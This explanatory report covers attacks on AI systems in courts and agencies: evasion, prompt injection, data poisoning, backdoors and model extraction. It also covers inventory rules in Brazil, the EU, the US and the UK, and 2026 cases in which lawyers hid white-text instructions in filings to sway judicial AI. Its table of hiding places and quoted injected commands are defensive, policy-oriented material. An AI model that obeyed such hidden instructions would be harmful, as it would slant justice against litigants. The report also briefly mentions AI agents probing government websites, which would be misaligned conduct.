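# Attacks on AI systems in courts and government agencies, and the safeguards for security and transparency

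## AI in courts and agencies, and how it can be attacked

Courts and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise case files, confirm applicants' identities, flag claims that look fraudulent and analyse evidence. People with a stake in the outcome can try to manipulate these systems. Security researchers call it an attack when someone deliberately makes a system give a wrong answer, stop working or leak information. Detecting an attack usually requires finding out how the system reached its output, but often nobody can do this, a problem known as opacity.

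Four kinds of system matter most here, and they differ in how much of their input comes from outsiders. A language model generates text in response to text. A judge might ask one for a two-page summary of a long case file written mostly by the parties. Security specialists call such material untrusted content, meaning anything a system processes that an outsider wrote or could have altered. Face matching compares two pictures of a face, such as a selfie and a driving licence photograph when someone claims unemployment benefit online. It often comes with a liveness check, which tests whether the face belongs to a living person who is present.

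A risk score is a number that an authority computes about a person or claim and uses to decide whom to check, detain or refuse. A benefits agency might score every new claim and send the highest scores to an investigator. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which administers the country's courts, launched a related system called Atalaia in June 2026. According to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário*, it searches lawsuits nationwide for artificial claims and abusive mass litigation. The public has less direct contact with software that produces evidence, such as a program that takes a mixed DNA sample from a crime scene and calculates how strongly it points to a suspect. The police, the laboratory and the supplier enter data into the program, but the suspect never does.

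### How widely courts and agencies use it

In the summer of 2025, 51 chief information officers of US states and territories answered *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) from NASCIO, their association. Of these, 82% said employees in their own organisation used generative AI tools in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The 82% is a share of technology offices, not of state employees. Pilot projects were under way in 90% of the states. Staff used the tools to summarise legislation and contracts, and some states used them to analyse responses to tenders, which bidders write with money at stake. States were also starting to offer public chatbots for questions about unemployment and other benefits.

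Controls lagged behind use. In the same survey, 84% of the officers reported an inventory of uses, but only 41% required disclosure from software providers. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reported on a newer NASCIO study, which found that many new AI leadership posts in state governments lack staff, funding and authority. In January, Google, which sells AI to government, released a survey of 250 federal IT leaders. *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) reported that 54% used AI to process documents and data, and 34% used decision-support tools for fraud detection, resource planning and other tasks.

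Brazil's courts began 2026 with about 75 million pending cases, which partly explains their interest in automation. Meia Hora's *IA está presente em 6 de cada 10 órgãos públicos federais* (2026) reported on a national survey of public bodies, which found that 94% of judicial bodies used AI in 2025, compared with 59% of all federal and state bodies. In the latest project count, CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), the rows by starting year add up to 157 projects, of which 128 began in 2024 or 2025. An earlier CNJ survey, covered in O Dia's *Uso de inteligência artificial no Judiciário aumentou 26% desde 2022, aponta CNJ* (2024), found 140 projects in 94 bodies, but the respondents differed, so the two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate. CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) found AI in operation at 33 of 51 courts (65%). This figure is probably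 lower than 94% because CNJ asked about projects, while the national survey asked about any use of AI.

Judges also use AI outside official projects. CNJ surveyed 1,041 judges, and Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reported that 84% use AI at work, up from 13.3% in 2024. The increase is so large that a change in the sample or wording may explain some of it. Two thirds of the users have AI summarise case files. Nearly 59% of judges rely on versions they pay for themselves, so a court that lists only the systems it bought will miss many of the tools used on its files.

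### Five attacks, and what each attacker must touch

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and controls. Control is the most useful category for someone who has to secure a system. An attacker may control some of the data a model learns from, the labels on those data, the model's internal parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives once in use. The least demanding capability is query access, the ability to send inputs and read the answers.

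Evasion means making a working model give the wrong answer by altering only its input. In the laboratory, researchers compute the smallest change that will flip the result. They have also printed patterned spectacle frames that make a face recognition system miss a person or take them for someone else. Real attackers more often use simpler methods, so an agency that prepares only for mathematically optimised attacks will be poorly prepared. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, the identity-checking service of several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face step in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of others. The count does not show how many succeeded, but federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified in a $2.5 million unemployment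 fraud. In a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, researchers examined 4,600 images about which the detector was unsure and found 100 that attackers had altered, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring.

Prompt injection is text written so that a language model reading it treats it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system, as a member of the public could with a benefits chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in a document that someone else asks the model to process. The attacker needs to control only one document, and any litigant can submit one because courts must accept filings. Parties have already tried this in filings in Brazil and Connecticut, and CNJ (2026) has considered a technical opinion on the vulnerability from the judiciary's national AI committee. Indirect injection can do more than slant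 a summary. Vassilev and colleagues also class some indirect injections as attacks on availability, which stop a system from working properly, and others as attacks on privacy.

Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from or looks things up in, so that its later answers change. Attackers can often reach this data through ordinary applications, because many agencies retrain scoring models on past cases, and applicants wrote a good part of those cases. Suppose a fraud ring files hundreds of small claims that share an unusual feature and are otherwise in order. Staff approve them, the approvals enter the training data as examples of honest claims, and the next version of the model gives claims with that feature lower fraud scores. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning, since the attacker doesn't alter the labels, which the agency's own staff supply. Poisoning that degrades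 a model across the board usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases leaves those figures almost unchanged, and Vassilev and colleagues describe it as notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Someone must first plant the behaviour through the training data, the code or the model itself, and someone must later present the trigger. Researchers have built face recognition systems in which ordinary sunglasses or earrings served as the trigger. A buyer who tests such a system only on faces without the trigger will find nothing wrong with it. The risk is greatest when an agency outsources the training, because it then sees neither the data nor the process.

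Model extraction means reconstructing a model using only query access, by sending it inputs and studying its answers. The copy may be valuable in itself, but a fraudster would mainly use it for practice. An attacker can search the copy at leisure for inputs that fool it and then try them on the original, because an input that fools one model often fools another that does the same task. Researchers attacked Proofpoint's commercial email filter this way. Attackers can also skip the copy and probe the real system directly, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A claimant who files once a year cannot send that many, but an insider with a login can, and perhaps so can anyone who buys the same commercial product.

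Keeping a model's design confidential slows attackers but does not stop them. It pushes them from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, towards black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it and works through the normal interface. Defences also offer incomplete protection. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms. One research team designed attacks for 13 published defences against evasion and got past all of them.

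### Attack and honest error

AI systems can also fail without being attacked. The best-known failure in legal work is the invented citation, in which a language model produces a reference to a judgment that does not exist. Veja reported that 87.5% of judges in the CNJ survey named such inventions as a risk. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their taxonomy because no adversary causes it. An attack is deliberate interference with an input, the data or the model to change what the system does. A lawyer who files an invented citation without checking it has been careless and may face sanctions, but has not attacked the court's AI.

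A low error rate in testing does not protect a system against deliberate attack. If a hypothetical system misreads 1 in 100 ordinary claims, 1,000 claims will produce about ten mistakes, spread among people who did not try to cause them. A fraudster who discovers what those ten claims have in common can file 1,000 more like them. The measured error rate was accurate for ordinary claims, but it did not cover claims chosen to mislead the system.

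An attack and an ordinary error can look alike. A summary that omits a party's best argument may reflect a hidden instruction or a weak model, and telling which requires the source document and a record of what the model received. Incident statistics seldom separate the two. MeriTalk's *Survey Finds AI Governance Gaps Across Federal, State, and Local Governments* reports that 44% of 810 public-sector IT staff surveyed in the United States and Britain said AI-related security incidents had risen over the past year. SolarWinds, which sells monitoring software, commissioned the survey, and "AI-related" could cover an employee pasting confidential records into a chatbot as well as an attack on a model. The 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites are a separate category, because they were attacks by AI systems rather than on them.

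### Who would attack, and why

| Attacker | What they want | What they can usually touch |
|---|---|---|
| Litigants and their lawyers | A summary, draft or ruling that favours their side | Their own filings and exhibits |
| Claimants and applicants | Approval of one claim, or a lower risk score | Their own forms, documents and photographs |
| Organised fraudsters | A method that works many times over | Many claims, stolen identities, repeated queries |
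| Suppliers | To keep the contract and hide defects; in the worst case, lasting access | Training data, source code, the model and its updates |
| Foreign states | Confidential files, disruption, influence over decisions | Whatever they can break into, including suppliers |

The evidence for these rows is uneven. Court filings document attempts by litigants, and prosecutors have documented fraud against face checks. Suppliers are on the list mainly because of their access. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a supplier of model technology may add malicious code, and a supplier can also unknowingly pass on a compromise from further up the chain. The row on foreign states is an inference from what the files would be worth to them, not from any documented attack on a court's language model. People who defend US state systems in general have become less confident. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity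 Study* (2026) found that the share of state security chiefs who were very or extremely confident in their ability to protect public data fell from 48% in 2022 to 22% in 2026.

Most of the attackers in the table do not need to break into the system, because it is designed to accept their input. A court or benefits office must accept that input to do its job.

### Three sources of opacity

Whether anyone notices an attack depends a good deal on who can see how the system works. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and models too complex to interpret.

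Secrecy may protect a supplier's trade secrets or keep fraudsters from learning which answers lower a score, but it may also be little more than a habit of not publishing. In April 2026 New York announced that it would extend AI Pro, an assistant built on Google's Gemini, from a pilot of 1,200 people to more than 100,000 state employees. In an opinion piece, *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*, Sofi (2026) objected that the state called the tool a "secure environment" without pointing to any document that explained the phrase. The safeguards may well exist, but outsiders have no way to tell.

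A government office that lacks technical knowledge may not understand an AI system even when everything about it is open, including the supplier's complete source code. In a survey covered by MeriTalk, 45% of federal respondents and 43% of state and local respondents named a shortage of skilled staff as a barrier to adopting AI. Meia Hora reported that 40% of municipal governments in Brazil named lack of training as an obstacle.

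A large model combines so many learned parameters that even specialists cannot tell from them why a given input produced a given answer. This complexity directly affects security. Vassilev and colleagues review a finding that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Publication and training address secrecy and ignorance, but they do not reduce this complexity.

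Opacity makes an attack more dangerous in four ways. The attack may go unnoticed, because a manipulated risk score looks like any other and a slanted summary reads as fluently as a fair one. The agency cannot inspect the system it bought, so it relies on the supplier's word, even when the supplier is the weak point. Researchers, journalists and auditors outside the agency cannot inspect it either. Finally, the person affected cannot contest the result. If a poisoned model marked an honest claimant as a fraud, she would have to prove a fault in a system that neither she nor her caseworker can examine.

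## Listing the systems, who can reach them and which rules apply

An authority cannot test or monitor an AI system that it does not know it has. When researchers find a flaw in a commercial product, the authority's security staff first have to find out whether anyone in the organisation uses the product. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes one such flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside office software. A single email, even unopened, could make the assistant leak sensitive data. The flaw no longer exists, but an office without an inventory could not have told whether it was at risk.

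Courts also need an inventory to answer simple questions from litigants. In the Connecticut case, a claimant hid text addressed to AI reviewers in his filings, and the court stated that it did not use AI to review them. A court can say this with confidence only if it knows which tools its judges and clerks use. Many Brazilian courts would struggle to say it because so many judges there pay for their own tools.

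### Fifteen fields for a national inventory

*Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), which the plenary of Brazil's Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) approved on 9 June, recommends that the national survey of the courts' AI systems should establish how exposed each system is to attack, as well as which systems the courts have. The answers would go into Sinapses, CNJ's national platform for registering and sharing these systems, so that courts could keep them up to date. The note is guidance, and CNJ left any binding rules on the subject for later.

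CNJ proposed that Sinapses record at least fifteen fields for each system. The table shows example entries for two invented systems at the same court. One summarises petitions for judges, and the other forecasts next month's caseload from monthly counts.

| Field | What it reveals about exposure | Petition summariser | Statistics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Who would gain from a wrong answer | Summarise a petition for the judge | Forecast caseload for the planning office |
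| Type of model | Which attacks could work | Language model | Simple statistical model |
| Generative AI | Whether the output is free text that can carry a slant | Yes | No |
| External documents | Whether outsiders can put content in front of the model | Yes, every petition and exhibit | No |
| Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images into text | Whether instructions can arrive inside a picture or scan | Yes | No |
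| Links to case management systems | How far a wrong output can travel | Saves summaries in the case file | Reads monthly totals only |
| Knowledge bases the model looks things up in | Whether someone could poison a second source | Past judgments | None |
| Confidential data | What a leak would expose | Sealed family cases | None |
| Output filters | Whether anything stops a forbidden answer | Blocks passwords and sealed names | None |
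| Separation of suspicious content | Whether hidden text reaches the model with the visible text | None | No documents to separate |
| Audit trail | Whether staff can reconstruct what happened | Keeps summaries, but not the text the model received | Keeps each month's input file |
| Human supervision | Who would notice a wrong answer | A clerk who seldom opens the full petition | A planner who compares it with last year |
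| Incident response | Whether staff know whom to tell | No procedure | General IT procedure |
| History of adversarial tests | Whether anyone has tried to break it | None | None |
| Stage | Whether people already rely on it | In use | In use |

Neither system has undergone an adversarial test, and the court should test the summariser first. Anyone who files a petition can submit text to its model, and each litigant has a reason to want a favourable summary. If an instruction hidden in a petition worked, the clerk would see only a fluent summary. Nobody could reconstruct the attack afterwards, because the court did not keep the text the model received.

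The statistics tool does not process any text written by outsiders. A law firm could raise the forecast by filing thousands of lawsuits, but it would have to prepare them all and would gain almost nothing. CNJ's order of priority also leaves this tool out of the first round of work, which should cover systems that use generative AI or language models on external documents, for tasks such as summarising, sorting and drafting.

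The order can change quickly. If the statistics team added a function that read petitions and classified them by subject, the answer on external documents would change from no to yes, and the tool would need testing before its next use. A court should update the entry whenever a system gains a new input or link, not just once a year.

A "yes" in any of the seven fields from output filters onwards can mean very little. CNJ warns that human supervision can become a formality in courts with many cases, and that very short tests can create a false sense of security. It also fears that courts would give purely formal answers if it demanded every safeguard at once, so it proposes introducing them in stages. A court would declare early on whether a system processes external documents, and would take on regular adversarial audits only at the advanced level. An inventory would be more reliable if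 courts had to support each "yes" with evidence, such as the date of the last test and a sample log entry.

### Who can reach each system

The fifteen fields are most useful for assessing attacks that arrive in documents. They do not record who supplied the model, which version is running, where its training data came from or who has a login. An authority needs those details to judge the risk of data poisoning, backdoors and model extraction, so it should add a short access list to each entry. The list can follow the kinds of control that Vassilev and colleagues use to describe attackers.

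Every litigant can supply input to the hypothetical summariser. Court staff with a login can send it repeated queries and study the answers. Whoever maintains the collection of past judgments can change what the model looks up, and the supplier can change the model through an update. The list for the statistics tool might include only a few planners and the database team. Such a list also shows which attacks would need help from inside the court.

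Courts have only recently started to consider that outsiders might manipulate their AI systems. The Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, a state court in northern Brazil, has an assistant called ADA that analyses documents, transcribes hearings and drafts texts. In *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026), the court's analysts observed that earlier governance documents had concentrated on misuse by judges and staff, and they extended the court's policy to cover manipulation by litigants and lawyers.

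The inventory should also cover offices that do not decide cases. Smith points out that the person most likely to put a party's document through AI software may be the opposing solicitor. A tax or benefits agency that defends its decisions in court therefore needs to list its legal department's tools as well as its caseworkers'.

### Brazil's rules for courts

Brazil already has binding rules on AI in courts. CNJ Resolution 615/2025 replaced a resolution from 2020 and updated the rules for generative AI. AI may assist with decisions but may not replace the judge. The resolution also sorts systems by risk, and CNJ wants that assessment to consider exposure to attack, without a separate classification for it.

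Article 10, which the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre reproduces in full, bans several uses of AI. Courts may not develop or use systems whose results people cannot review. They may not base judicial decisions on AI that predicts crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour. The article also bans ranking people by their behaviour or social situation to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are, and using biometrics to recognise emotions.

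Courts must keep monitoring their systems for banned uses. If a permitted tool comes to be used in a banned way, the court must stop using it and record the reasons in Sinapses, where the national AI committee can examine them. Those entries could be as useful to security staff at other courts as the list of working systems, since their own court may be running the same tool.

### The EU's duties and their new dates

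The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, such as a court or agency, uses it. Annex III to the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk. They include helping judges research and interpret facts and law, assessing eligibility for public benefits, and many uses in policing, migration and border control.

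Several of these duties are directly relevant to attacks. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that explain the system's accuracy, its known limits and how people should oversee it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. An instruction hidden in a filing fits the description of an input designed to cause mistakes, although the article does not mention prompt injection by name.

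Public bodies must also assess how most of these systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them (Article 27). Providers and public authorities must register the systems in an EU database (Article 49), and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation (Article 86).

Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors. The earlier date matters more for courts and agencies. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas,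 lists biometrics, migration and access to essential services among the fields it covers, and the National Law Review adds law enforcement.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the technical duties and the impact assessment. It does not cover the registration duty in Article 49, which is in Section 5. However, an authority cannot easily register a system as high-risk before the classification rules apply, so most registration will probably also start in December 2027.

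Older systems may have longer to comply. Under the European Union amendments, if a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, further units of the same type and model are exempt from the new duties until the design changes significantly. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that buys a summariser in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two years before the robustness rules apply. It is unclear when routine updates to a language model add up to a significant change in design.

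A summariser might not be classed as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including some that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. A provider could argue that summarising a petition is preparation, although a slanted summary may influence the judge's later work. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, but the Omnibus has reduced the information it must provide when registering. An authority that tests only high-risk systems could therefore miss the tool most vulnerable to hidden instructions.

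### US agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced guidance from the Biden administration. It applies to executive agencies, so it does not cover US federal courts. Agencies must list their AI uses at least once a year, submit the list to OMB and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish such lists.

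M-25-21 sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. A fraud score would probably qualify if a benefits agency stopped payments because of it. The agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact in writing and monitor it afterwards. It must also train the operators, maintain human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had one year, until April 2026, to apply these practices or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

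The testing requirement focuses on how the system is likely to perform in real use. An agency could probably meet it by testing a large sample of ordinary claims, without trying the kind a fraudster would submit. The inventory is limited too, because security staff can learn from it that a system exists, but not necessarily which outsiders can send it input.

### The UK standard and the rules for judges

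The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for public records about algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting it. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the template, and later specified which other public bodies must use it. A full record lists the tool's owner, its role in a decision, the data and model it uses, how staff review the result and the risks the owner has identified. Of the public registers compared here, the ATRS comes closest to showing an outsider how a decision is made.

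Judges in England and Wales work under separate rules. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) announced the current guidance, which applies to judges, tribunal members and their support staff, including clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025), the guidance dates from 31 October 2025 and replaced a version that was six months old. It now covers white text, the best-known form of hidden text.

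The judiciary added a second document on 9 October 2026. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains how the courts will adopt and oversee AI tools, and commits them to using AI to support judicial decisions without replacing them. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that a central steering group alone will oversee the development, piloting and deployment of tools. Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026) adds that judges may use only approved tools, which must store data in the UK, provide business-grade data protection and have web access switched off.

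If judges follow these rules, the steering group's approvals will also serve as an inventory. Brazil's courts lack this advantage. Switching off web access also removes one source of hidden instructions, because the tool cannot fetch a web page that an attacker has prepared, but the filings that a judge uploads can still contain such instructions.

Several tasks in the judiciary's pilots depend on such material. Rose lists summarising, redaction, document analysis and building chronologies among them. The Ministry of Justice also plans to test AI assistants in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. The assistants would analyse case material, research the law and identify cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court*.

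As its main protection, the position statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. CNJ also asks for human review, but considers it insufficient unless the reviewer can see logs, sources and suspicious passages. CNJ's view is more convincing, because a judge who checks a summary only for factual errors may not notice that an argument has been left out.

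Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) covers the Civil Justice Council's final report of 29 October, which makes 15 recommendations on lawyers' use of AI to prepare court documents. For example, witnesses of fact would certify that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements. The council's terms of reference excluded judges' own use of AI.

### What public registers show and withhold

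A public register lets a benefits claimant or journalist find out that a system exists, but it can also help an attacker choose a target. An authority should therefore publish enough for people to know when a system affects them, and record test results and missing safeguards in a fuller internal inventory.

| Register | Who must enter systems | Police and migration |
|---|---|---|
| Sinapses, Brazil | Courts and councils under CNJ's control | Outside its scope, because it covers the judiciary |
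| EU database | Providers, and public authorities that use high-risk systems | In a closed section, with fewer details |
| US agency inventories | Executive agencies, except defence and intelligence | Federal agencies must take part but can withhold sensitive uses |
| ATRS, UK | Central departments and some other public bodies | Voluntary for local police forces; the Home Office must take part, with security exemptions |

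The EU sets the most explicit limits on who can see records of police and migration systems. Article 49(4) of the AI Act requires systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control to be registered in a section of the EU database that only the European Commission and designated national authorities can open. Even these entries omit the short description of inputs and operating logic required for other high-risk systems. An official who searched the closed section for systems that read applicants' documents might therefore not find them.

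In the UK, outsiders have sometimes had to use freedom of information law to get information that a register did not include. In 2024, after a long dispute over disclosure, the campaign group Privacy International obtained documents on a Home Office tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should act on. Officials may have good reasons to hide how such a tool ranks cases, but those are much weaker reasons for hiding that it exists.

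Figures on how complete these inventories and records are remain patchy, and the best ones are a little old. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined inventories from 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. In a later review of 11 agencies, GAO counted 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Some of that rise may come from better reporting. In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) records on the government's website in January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that the standard would be mandatory. The number has grown since.

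To estimate how many systems are missing from its register, an authority needs a second source to compare it with, such as purchase records, software logs or a confidential staff survey. In the two Brazilian surveys, far more judicial bodies reported using AI than had an official project in operation, which suggests that the number missing can be large.

Independent bodies can check entries that the public cannot see. Under the AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights may request documentation on high-risk systems. The European Union amendments direct those requests to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, and require it to respond without undue delay. This kind of inspection may be the only outside check on whether the entries in a closed register are accurate.

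## Hidden instructions in court filings

In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States began to punish lawyers and litigants who put instructions for AI systems in their filings, in text that human readers would not see. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, and it takes no more technical skill than changing the colour of a font.

### How a PDF reaches a language model

A PDF from a word processor stores its characters as data, with instructions for drawing them in a certain font, size, colour and position. A person reads the drawn page, but most AI tools take the characters from the file's text layer, which also lets people search and copy the text. Scanned documents often have a text layer too, because OCR software adds one behind the picture of the page. Before the first known cases, the US judge Schlegel warned in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* that this gap could lead a court's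 software to process one document while the judge reads another.

Suppose a clerk asks a court's AI assistant to summarise a petition in ten lines.

1. The assistant extracts the text layer. Colour, size and position usually drop out here, so a white sentence on a white page becomes ordinary text.
2. The assistant joins this text to the court's standing instructions and the clerk's request, which makes one long sequence.
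3. The language model processes the whole sequence together and generates the summary piece by piece. Anything in the sequence can influence each piece.

A language model reads its instructions and the documents it processes as one sequence of text, with no firm boundary between commands and data. A conventional database program can keep the two separate, so that it never runs a name on a form as a command. Developers can put markers around a petition and train the model to prioritize the court's instructions, but the markers are also text in the sequence, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the petition.

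White text hides the instruction from the clerk and the opposing lawyer, but a model would probably respond to it in much the same way as to black text. A tool that works only from an image of the page would miss the white text. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the bar association in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, writes in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that few systems rely on the image alone when a PDF already has a text layer.

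### Where an instruction can hide

The judicial intelligence centre of Minas Gerais (CIJMG), which advises the state's judges, published the technical note *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* on 5 May 2026. The note lists, in four groups, the places where instructions can be hidden in court filings.

| Group | Hiding places | What a reader of the page sees |
|---|---|---|
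| Invisible text | Letters in the background colour, tiny or transparent type, text underneath other elements | Blank space |
| Characters and word order | Characters of zero width, reversed writing, word order that forms a command once software processes it, first letters of paragraphs that spell out a message | Nothing, or a paragraph that looks ordinary |
| File data | Comments in the properties of a PDF or Word file, or in HTML code | Nothing |
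| Context | Image captions, bibliographic references, technical sections, the end of a long document | The instruction itself, for anyone who reads that far |

The last group relies on tired readers skipping parts of a document. An instruction in a caption on page 140 of an expert report is in plain view, but a clerk who asked for a summary is unlikely to read that page. Comments in file properties are a threat only if the court's tool passes those properties to the model. In the known cases where accounts describe the technique, it is nearly always white text, the simplest on the list.

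In July the Tribunal de Justiça do Acre formally adopted the note for its own judges.

### Parauapebas, May 2026

Sagin describes a ruling by the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, as Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. A worker had claimed R$842,500 from an employer. White text in the worker's petition told AI systems to contest it only superficially and not to challenge the documents, regardless of any other command.

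Only a defendant contests a claim, so the instruction's wording best fits an AI tool used by the employer's lawyers. According to Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, however, the judge found that the claimant's lawyers had targeted any AI system used by the other side or by the court. The employer never responded to the claim, so the instruction had no defence to weaken.

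Galileu, an AI assistant for labour courts across Brazil, processed the petition. AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) reproduces a statement from the regional labour court that developed the tool. According to the statement, Galileu flagged the passage, alerted the user and excluded the passage from further processing. Judge Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior then examined the text himself before deciding what to do. The developer had an interest in presenting its tool well, but Zeller, summarizing the ruling, also credits Galileu with the discovery.

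The judge fined two lawyers jointly 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 or $16,000. Zeller writes that their law firms were fined, but the passages of the judgment that Sagin quotes hold the lawyers who signed responsible. The judge also notified the state bar, which suspended them for 30 days as a precaution, according to Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026). Sagin dates the ruling to 12 May. The developer's statement gives "Wednesday (May 12th)", but that week's Wednesday was the 13th, which is probably the correct date.

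### Bahia, July 2026

The most detailed account of a detection comes from the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, the labour appeal court for Bahia. On 1 July 2026, a three-judge panel decided a motorcycle courier's appeal against his former employer. The last page of the appeal had a sentence in white text, just below the lawyer's name, calling for the court to grant every request.

Galileu raised an alert for "anomalous imperative behaviour", but it highlighted only the last words of the sentence. Staff copied the text into Microsoft Word, where the whole sentence appeared. The court's IT department and the team behind Galileu confirmed the finding. The reporting judge, Léa Nunes, wrote that she had ignored the instruction completely.

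The panel fined the lawyer 10% of the updated value of the claim and a separate R$30,000. Nunes had wanted the client to share the fines, but her two colleagues disagreed because the client had played no part in the deception, and she adopted their reasoning. The panel also referred the lawyer to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors.

The courier then won his appeal. The panel awarded him overtime, compensation for shortened breaks, extra pay for stockroom work and a penalty because the employer had paid his severance in instalments. He won something on every point he had raised, so the result came close to what the hidden sentence demanded. Readers can still check that the decision rests on the evidence, because the judges went through the testimony and explained why they rejected the employer's witness.

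The appeal was dated 6 May, about a week before the Parauapebas ruling, so that ruling could not have deterred this lawyer.

### Minas Gerais and other Brazilian courts

There is little evidence from Minas Gerais itself. OECD's *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil* mentions hidden commands aimed at the state court's AI systems, followed by sanctions and investigations. The entry is a short AI-generated summary that doesn't give a case number, the wording of the commands or the amount of any sanction. In May, CIJMG called decisions on hidden instructions scarce, and the Brazilian precedents it described all concerned invented citations or laws. The reports may be accurate, but they don't show what the commands were or whether any AI read them.

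One of CIJMG's examples closely resembles text from real petitions in another state. According to Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026), judges in São Paulo found the same three demands in white text in one lawyer's standardised petitions. Either CIJMG took its example from those petitions or the wording was already circulating.

More cases followed, including two in Brazil's Supreme Court. Some fines are in multiples of the monthly minimum wage.

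| Court and time of ruling or report | What the text asked for | How the court found it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo state courts, May | Free legal aid, urgent relief and a summons for the defendant | Judges found it while using AI tools | Ten minimum wages; claims rejected |
| Sousa, Paraíba, June | No details | The judge found it while analysing the case | R$32,800 |
| A São Paulo labour court, by October | A draft judgment dismissing the claim | No details | Ten minimum wages, for two lawyers |
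| Superior Court of Justice, Sixth Panel, September | A reading of the petition that favoured the defence | No details | Referral to the bar and prosecutors |
| Superior Court of Justice, Second Panel, September | No details | No details | 10% of the claim, paid by a municipality |
| Supreme Court, Justice Zanin, September | A ruling in favour of the appeal | No details | Two minimum wages; referrals |
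| Supreme Court, Justice Moraes, by 1 October | Refusal of all GPT commands | The court's security software | R$5,000; referrals |

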